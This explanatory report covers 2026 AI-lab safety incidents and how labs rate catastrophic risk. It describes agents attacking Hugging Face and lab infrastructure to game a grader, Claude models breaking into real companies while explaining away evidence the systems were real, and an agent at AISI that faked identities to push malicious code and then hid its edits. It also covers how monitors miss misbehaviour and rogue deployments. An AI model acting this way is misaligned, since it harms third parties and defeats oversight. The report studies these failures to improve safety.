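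METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic grader worked. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the grader to check how they had done it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

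Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Cheating also spread from agent to agent in Vaid's experiments.

The sandbox failed because the package store had flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI was not running its existing monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, on these tests. The agents also lacked the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that these safeguards could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

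OpenAI learned of the attack only after it was over. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and a day later it connected them to the break-in.

That alert came from a separate episode on OpenAI's own research computers. Agents had used a recently published flaw in the operating system to take control of a machine and move through the connected network. On the same day, in another test run, agents using a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and regained administrator access to the package store. They then took control of a research cluster and reached credentials for OpenAI's cloud services. They also created connections that may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. OpenAI reports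 no effect on customer data.

OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and removed the package store from the test environment. It also paused training of models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its monitors now have to cover all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

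### Claude models on the open internet

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside company had built exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

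- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four it recognized that the company's systems were real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet were real. It then talked itself out of that possibility, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
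- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's later alignment assessment, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, although Claude may share some blind spots with the models it reviews.

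In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with stronger hints that the setting was real, it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

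Anthropic has since added monitoring, hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners. It has also begun testing models for these behaviors before release. In one simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an accident with the same model. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' hacking filters. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations.

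In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

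The activity began on July 25. On July 28 a general security monitor flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It is introducing monitors that watch tests as they run, tighter control of internet access, and checks that agents can solve their tasks in the intended way.

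### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic uses classifiers, models that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly.

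The cause was a software setting, intended only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging. Nobody reviewing flagged conversations would have seen that any were missing. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing.

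The classifiers exist to stop deliberate misuse, but the gap was an accident. To exploit it, an attacker would still have had to get hired, which Anthropic thinks was probably possible.

### Hidden and evident failures

Hidden failures, unlike evident ones, go unnoticed until someone needs the part that failed, and they can then make another problem much worse. MIRI's engineer gives the example of a valve that should cut off fuel to a malfunctioning furnace. If the valve is stuck open, nobody finds out until the furnace malfunctions, and what should have been an expensive shutdown becomes a deadly fire.

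| Failure | Kind | Time before the organization recognized it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package store stops working | Evident | Less than a day |
| AISI's agents act against real people | Evident once an alarm went off | 3 days |
| OpenAI's agents run code at Hugging Face | Evident to Hugging Face, hidden from OpenAI | 9 days |
| Internet connection left open in Anthropic's tests | Hidden | About 6 months |
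| Anthropic's classifiers do not cover contractors | Hidden | 11 months |

The message board at OpenAI does not clearly belong to either group, because staff saw it within about two weeks but did not understand its importance until much later. People close to a failure can notice it without the people who could stop it finding out.

Hidden failures last a long time mainly because nobody tests the safeguard, and that is easy to change. If a safeguard breaks once every ten years on average and staff test it once a year, a break goes unnoticed for an average of six months, so the safeguard is down about 5% of the time. Weekly tests cut that to about 0.1%. Anthropic could have shortened the gap from eleven months to a day by sending a test message through the contractors' platform every day and checking that the classifiers blocked it.

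Regular testing works less well when the failure is in the model itself, because training can turn visible failures into hidden ones, as MIRI's engineer warned. For example, if a lab penalizes a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may keep taking them without mentioning them, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning would record an improvement. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a report Anthropic published in August, thezvi (2026) notes that the company had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure.

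A working monitor can also miss the problem. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old incidents, those that reviewed transcripts afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior.

### Could known practice have prevented them?

In Perrow's theory, nobody could have foreseen a true normal accident. But almost any accident looks preventable afterward, so a fairer test is whether the organization already knew of a practice that would have prevented it.

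The Hugging Face attack comes closest to Perrow's description. OpenAI calls it "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had trained models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks they generalized this to channels they improvised. In early May, hardly anyone would have predicted that agents would use a store for software packages to exchange messages.

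By July, staff had already seen the message board, the internet access and the takeover of the package store, but OpenAI still restarted the tests without its reasoning monitors. It was already using such monitors on most of its internal coding agents and many training runs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test's creators had also estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. The first message board may have been a normal accident, but the attack two months later was mostly a failure to act on warnings.

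The other cases look more like ordinary lapses. On July 19 OpenAI's agents exploited a published flaw that nobody had fixed on the machine. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if someone had isolated the test environments as intended. Checking a connection before a test is routine. AISI had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's classifiers already existed, and someone only had to make sure they were on.

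If known practice would have prevented most of these accidents, the labs are still above any floor that might exist. They can reduce their risk a good deal by consistently applying practices they already follow in some places. But accidents caused by lapses don't show how low the risk could go without those lapses.

New lapses may also appear as fast as staff fix old ones. OpenAI warns that security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, which is close to Perrow's idea of an unforeseen combination. A lab that changes its systems constantly could therefore have lapses at a steady rate, even if each one is preventable. OpenAI plans to have AI models continuously attack its defenses, which could lower that rate if the models find the gaps before other agents do.

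The models' own conduct is harder to blame on a lapse. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The company's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. The drop from 80% to 30% in newer models suggests that training can help, but no known practice would bring the figure close to zero, so for now labs have to rely on containment for much of their safety.

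### What these cases leave out

The known accidents are those that organizations found and chose to publish. Hardly any of the 2026 cases were public before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16. Within a month OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all described accidents, and ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta later made a similar admission. A count of accidents by year would rise sharply in 2026, partly because people started looking.

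Even a serious search can miss things, as Anthropic's first one did. thezvi also criticizes the company's routine monitoring, in which a second stage of filtering cut false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases discarded most of the real problems. thezvi lists other errors Anthropic disclosed, including training on misaligned behavior and running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

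Outside investigators have had limited access. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, and the two organizations agreed on its scope, which excluded the message boards in May, the episode on July 19 and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's account of those matters. Three investigators spent six days on site with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Agents using that model had joined the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. METR says its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

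A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law require it after severe incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the planned fixes would work. Anthropic has agreed to a broader review of its incidents, with eight weeks of access that both sides can extend.

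Accident rates are also hard to calculate, because few cases come with a useful count of how many times an accident could have happened. In Anthropic's first search, 6 of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. At AISI, agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, and for Mythos 5 alone in 9 of 43. These overall rates differ by a factor of about 2,000, but they can't be used to compare how careful the two organizations were, because all of AISI's agents had internet access, while Anthropic counted every run that might have had it. AISI's runs were also not independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind.

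### Whether near misses predict disasters

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get.

Near misses are most useful for prediction when people know how many occur per accident. Norwegian railways recorded about 500 incidents per accident, so a change in the number of incidents gave them some idea of how many accidents to expect. Nobody knows the ratio for AI. OpenAI's two episodes, Anthropic's four break-ins and its classifier gap, and AISI's test make eight cases without a catastrophe. Even if these cases were independent and equally dangerous, they would rule out only a chance of catastrophe above about 31% per case.

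At OpenAI, small incidents came before a larger one of the same kind. In May, agents in training used exposed Hugging Face credentials and reached the internet without permission. In July, other agents did both on a far larger scale. OpenAI has found no evidence that all of the earlier activity was connected to the July attack, but it involved many of the same weaknesses. If staff had treated the earlier activity as a near miss, they could have fixed those weaknesses six weeks earlier.

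A catastrophe would require further steps. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts had put the yearly chance that agents escape a lab's control at 1%, the chance that escaped agents pursue catastrophic ends at 1%, and the chance that nobody can stop them at 10%. The combined risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year. After July 2026 the analysts would have to raise the first figure to nearly 100%, at least until the lab improved its containment, raising the total to about 1 in 1,000. They would have learned much less about the other two figures. METR found that OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test and to fool an automatic grader rather than people, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. AISI's case is more worrying in this respect, because the agent deceived real people to complete its task.

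If labs report fewer near misses, either their models have become safer or their monitors are catching less. A lab could distinguish the two by planting known examples of misbehavior in its records and counting how many the monitors find. Suppose that in one year the monitors catch 80% of the planted examples and 20 real incidents, which implies about 25 real incidents in all. If they catch 40% of the planted examples and 10 real incidents the next year, the total is still about 25, so the models are no safer. This method works only for the kinds of misbehavior that the lab thinks to plant.

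## How much risk the labs say remains

In August 2026, about a month after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic raised its published rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Whether a low risk is acceptable depends on the risk acceptance criterion, a stated level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead. Regulators of older industries often state this level as a probability, while AI labs mostly describe it in words.

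### Acceptable risk in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours applies separately to each type of system failure that could destroy an airliner. Regulators based it on accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million hours, with about a tenth caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures could each bring an aircraft down, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that total, or one per billion hours.

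Britain's nuclear regulator expects a new site's risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and its objective is 1 in 10 million. Between those two levels, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding any safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Below the objective, inspectors usually stop pressing for improvements, although the operator's legal duty continues. An operator who does only what inspectors ask will therefore settle near 1 in 10 million, a practical floor that the regulator chose openly.

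The AI Futures Project has proposed a risk cap of 1% a month for AI companies. Over a year, that allows more than 10,000 times the risk of Britain's upper number, for a much worse kind of accident.

Organizations that follow risk management standards choose their criteria while planning, before they analyze the risk, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. An organization that chooses them afterward can decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

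### What the labs' frameworks commit them to

AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their own policies for managing catastrophic risk. Most rely on capability thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, the company should have certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's 2025 framework has "high" and "critical" levels of ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and Google DeepMind's has "critical capability levels". OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face attack.

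A capability threshold mainly indicates inherent risk, while a tolerable probability limits residual risk. If two labs' models cross the same threshold and both labs install the safeguards they promised, one could be left with a yearly risk of 0.001% and the other with 1%, without either breaking its framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet.

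These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Most companies could promise more by adopting what their peers have already promised, since a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. That company would still score only 39% on risk analysis, compared with 75% on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that labs can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analyzing AI risk may still be under development. If so, labs may lack a numerical risk limit partly because they could not tell whether they were meeting it.

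They still think a stated tolerance is worth having. Without one, a company sets its acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders cannot easily see when its standards weaken.

Several companies measure their risk against their competitors' risk. This makes some sense for misuse, because a model that gives dangerous advice adds little danger if people can already get the same advice elsewhere. It makes much less sense for accidents. If five labs each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, the total risk is 4.9%. A sixth such lab raises the total to 5.9%, adding almost its full 1% even though it is no riskier than the others. Stelling and colleagues also warn that standards could fall across the industry if every company compares itself with the others.

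Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) avoids part of this problem by considering two kinds of risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic adds to the risk from other developers. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices.

Two governments have given the frameworks some legal force. Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to submit a framework and say in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code lets them choose their own criteria, usually levels of capability, and sets no maximum probability. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

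Companies can also rewrite their own rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz expects labs to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Such judgments may often be right, but they make a threshold much weaker than the limits on an airliner or a nuclear plant.

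### Four ratings in ten months

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of the risk that remains after its safeguards. It has rated the risk from misaligned models four times.

| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
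| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating. By "catastrophic", Anthropic means harms such as a threat to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. Anthropic does not give a probability for "low" or "very low", and thezvi doubts that either term has a strict definition.

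The ratings cover particular models rather than a year of operation, so they cannot be converted into a hazard rate. They also exclude risks from the next model, except the risk that a current model might corrupt it.

Their scope has changed too. In February, Anthropic included harm from a model's innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. In August, according to thezvi, it left out sloppy code and honest mistakes. Those are also accidents, and the incidents at OpenAI showed how much trouble models can cause without intending harm. The August rating was higher even though it excluded these mistakes.

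### How Anthropic builds its rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior after safeguards have done their work. It splits this total into three parts:

total risk = covered + uncovered + engineered

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through one of eight pathways. A model might hold back effort on safety research, sabotage that research, plant hidden weaknesses in code, or poison the training data of later models. It might also copy itself out of the company, run secretly inside it, or undermine other AI developers or governments. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises naturally but does harm through some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from a person or an AI system making a model misaligned on purpose.

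Anthropic then divides covered risk by type of misalignment. Some types it already knows about. Others are unknown and could be pervasive, appearing across many situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in a few. For each type,

risk = P × H × U

where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the harm expected if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

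| Misalignment | Probability and harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed, but low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm | Likely |

This structure makes it easier to see which assumption a critic rejects, but the verbal estimates allow a wide range of answers. For pervasive misalignment, suppose P is 1%, the chance of a catastrophe without safeguards is 10%, and safeguards fail 40% of the time. The risk is then 0.04%. If the three figures are instead 5%, 50% and 50%, the risk is 1.25%, about 30 times as high. Both sets of numbers fit the words "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

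The factors also depend on each other. If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, Anthropic's tests have already missed it, and thezvi argues that Anthropic's safeguards would then probably miss it too, which is a common-cause failure. The lower-risk example assumes that safeguards fail 40% of the time in general. If they fail 90% of the time against a model that has already fooled the testers, the risk rises from 0.04% to 0.09%.

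On risks its eight pathways might not cover, Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about what could go wrong and that the eight are sufficient. thezvi finds the list useful but does not accept that ruling out eight scenarios rules out the rest. Carpenter and colleagues have the same worry about any list of scenarios.

Anthropic considers engineered misalignment a low risk because it would be hard to carry out undetected and few people would have a motive. thezvi points out that this rating alone determines the overall one, since the total risk cannot be lower than the engineered risk, however small the covered risk is.

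### Arguments from not having seen something

Several of Anthropic's claims rely on the absence of evidence. It considers pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because it never found any in earlier models or in its alignment tests of the current ones. It rates the harm from known misalignment as low, partly because it has not seen models misbehaving covertly.

Finding no evidence of misalignment is less reassuring if a misaligned model could hide it. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If the tests would catch such a model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.1%. If the model can hide well enough that the tests would catch it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.2%.

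Anthropic therefore first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to deliberately undermine its oversight. Its evidence is that models do poorly when researchers ask them to disguise their actions or to reason without writing their thoughts down. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that this evidence also comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It also says that models' abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as the models grow.

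Its case for safeguards is stronger where a model would need many attempts to do serious harm. If monitors have a 30% chance of detecting each attempt, independent of the others, they have a 97% chance of detecting at least one of ten attempts. But the chances may not be independent. A monitor that cannot recognize a certain kind of misbehavior will miss it every time, and thezvi worries that a dangerous attempt might look like the minor misbehavior that staff already tolerate.

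Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. Constantin reports that the review took 24 minutes and that the model began by acknowledging its conflict of interest. According to thezvi, the model warned that models may have become too well fitted to Anthropic's alignment tests. This kind of review is a useful extra check on what a company leaves out, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude models can be trusted.

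thezvi came away from the report slightly less confident that the risk is low, having expected better arguments, and leaned toward rating it "medium". thezvi also praised Anthropic for disclosing many problems that it could have kept to itself.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, starting with the pilot in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its 2026 reviews, METR agrees with Anthropic about the level of risk but often finds the argument for it weak.

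In a March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it thought the alignment tests were less sensitive than the report claimed. The model might have recognized that it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehavior that METR knew about, so METR suspected that similar behavior remained undiscovered. METR added that it was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

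That record was less clean than anyone knew. Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of the same model, which the company later described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR's statement was still accurate because the break-in did not happen in public use, but knowing about it could have changed a reviewer's mind.

In May, METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had outgrown most of its tests. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher, up to 17% of the staff might have thought that it could. METR also found that Anthropic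 had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR examined the August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

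METR had much more access for the other part, on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which AI's contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had judged in August that they had not crossed it.

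METR's agreement makes it less likely that Anthropic is badly understating its risk. But the ratings are still imprecise because METR uses the same undefined words, and METR sometimes reaches the same answer for different reasons. Readers also can't check all of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted parts of what METR published about the pace of research.

### Rogue deployments at four companies

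METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also compares risk across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI.

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, the motive and, despite the safeguards, the opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

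The July attack on Hugging Face fits METR's finding that agents could do a good deal unnoticed, although it was not a rogue deployment in the full sense because OpenAI had started the agents itself. The attack ended before anyone at OpenAI had to stop it, so it is unclear how hard that would have been.

The companies could not veto METR's report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact details, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend or not very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. One reader commented that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they need the evaluation.

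METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher found weaknesses, but METR judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit. That assessment will need repeating as models' abilities improve.

### What investors learn about safety spending

Investors have their own reason to ask what safety work achieves, since an accident could ruin a lab. In November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. This was an important disclosure about growing risk, but it didn't estimate how much risk safety spending removes.

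In a public reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei listed decisions that had been costly for Anthropic but good for safety, such as delaying the release of Mythos and building strong safeguards against biological weapons. Such sacrifices are evidence that a company takes safety seriously. But to calculate the return on them, investors would also need to know the risk before and after each measure. If a billion dollars of safety work cut a lab's yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, but the lab described its risk only in words, it might say "very low" in both years, and the spending would appear to have achieved nothing.

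### Why the rating rose

Anthropic's rating rose while the company was adding safeguards, and it was still adding them at the end of August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Two explanations account for this increase better than a floor does, although a floor would also keep risk from falling despite more effort.

One source of risk is growing capability. In April, Anthropic rated Mythos Preview as riskier than earlier models and said it would have to speed up work on safeguards to keep risks low. It also saw "an achievable path to significant improvement" for the alignment failures it had found, so it did not present them as an irreducible floor. By August it had a still more capable internal model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release that model but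 was not slowing development broadly.

The other explanation is that Anthropic learned how much it had been missing. It cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for the higher rating, but said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The incidents are evidence about how well Anthropic understands its own risk, although Constantin describes the change as a response to uncertainty rather than new evidence. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if the company's argument is sound and 1% if it is flawed. Raising the chance of a flaw from 5% to 20% increases the overall risk from 0.06% to 0.21%, even if the models and safeguards stay the same.

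Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons is a clearer example. In August it retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to thezvi. Models released after February could not have changed the risk in February, so the revision reflects better knowledge. When Anthropic issued the original rating, its classifiers had failed to cover contractors for about nine months, and no one had noticed.

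Anthropic could separate these causes by reassessing old models. Suppose it had put the risk from Opus 4.6 at 0.1% in February, then revised that to 0.3% in August based on what it had learned since. Suppose also that Mythos 5 would have carried a 1.2% risk with February's safeguards but 0.6% with August's. The published figure would have risen sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%. Better knowledge would have tripled it, greater capability would have quadrupled it, and new safeguards would have halved it.

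To find evidence of a floor, a lab would have to keep the same model, add safeguards of several kinds, measure the risk equally well each time, and find that it had stopped falling. Severely harmful actions instead fell between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newer models. That comparison involves different models and a single exercise, but it suggests that more effort can still reduce the risk.

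## Expert estimates of how far effort can lower the risk

Anthropic rates its remaining risk in words such as "low", but some outside researchers give percentages. A single percentage cannot show whether the risk has a floor. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may think that more effort would cut it to 0.1%, or that nothing would cut it that far. Estimates from the same person for different levels of effort are more useful.

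### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, has estimated how far effort can lower the risk. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, each with less political support than the last and therefore less time and money for safety work.

| Plan | Who supports it | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years and heavy investment |
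| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. By these estimates, effort can remove at least 90% of the risk, far more than the half that Jones assumed in his economic model. Greenblatt still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

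The 7% is the risk under the most ambitious of five plans, and it is not a floor, because a plan with 20 years or better methods might do better. Two estimates are also too few to show whether the risk levels off as effort increases. If there is no floor, going from 75% to 7% means halving the risk about 3.4 times, and the same effort again would bring it to about 0.7%. If the floor is 6%, the same two estimates still fit, but repeating the effort would bring the risk only to 6.01%.

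An interviewer could learn more by asking for estimates at 10, 20 and 40 years, assuming that the international agreement held. An expert who answered 7%, 3.5% and 1.8% would expect the risk to keep falling, while one who answered 7%, 6.2% and 6.1% would expect it to reach a floor.

### Present methods, a ban and Compton's limit

In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, estimated that the chance of an AI takeover would be about 10 to 20% if labs followed a competent plan using already known methods and deployed transformative AI within ten years. Under such a plan, developers would have AI systems help check other systems' answers. They would also test a model in situations where it seemed to have a real opportunity to do something catastrophic, in case it was behaving well only until it gained power.

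Shlegeris called a 10% risk totally unacceptable for labs to impose on the world, and suggested aiming for 1%. Labs could get closer to that by automating research over a decade instead of a year, and by finding better arguments for safety than rough tests of behavior. The 1% was a target rather than a forecast, but it shows that Shlegeris thought the risk could be reduced below 10%.

MIRI's reliability engineer makes a rough guess that an international ban on superintelligence might divide the risk by 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research might divide it by another 10. If the risk starts at 5%, the lower of two median answers in a 2023 survey of AI experts, the two measures together would leave a risk of 50 to 500 in a million.

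The engineer compares this with a limit set by Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project. Some scientists there worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was above 3 in a million. The best case for AI would still be about 17 times Compton's limit, and the engineer doubts that anyone can achieve that best case.

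Most of the reduction in this estimate comes from deciding not to build superintelligence. Alignment research alone would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and the engineer does not explain why more research could not lower it further. The Manhattan Project's scientists understood the relevant physics well enough to check Compton's limit by calculation, but nobody can do a similar calculation for AI.

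### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in detail what a plan like Greenblatt's Plan A might involve. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They monitor each other's data centers, ban rapid AI self-improvement and make labs publish their research. In the mid-2030s, developers pause once their systems are about as capable as the best human experts, keep those systems in guarded data centers and put them to work on alignment.

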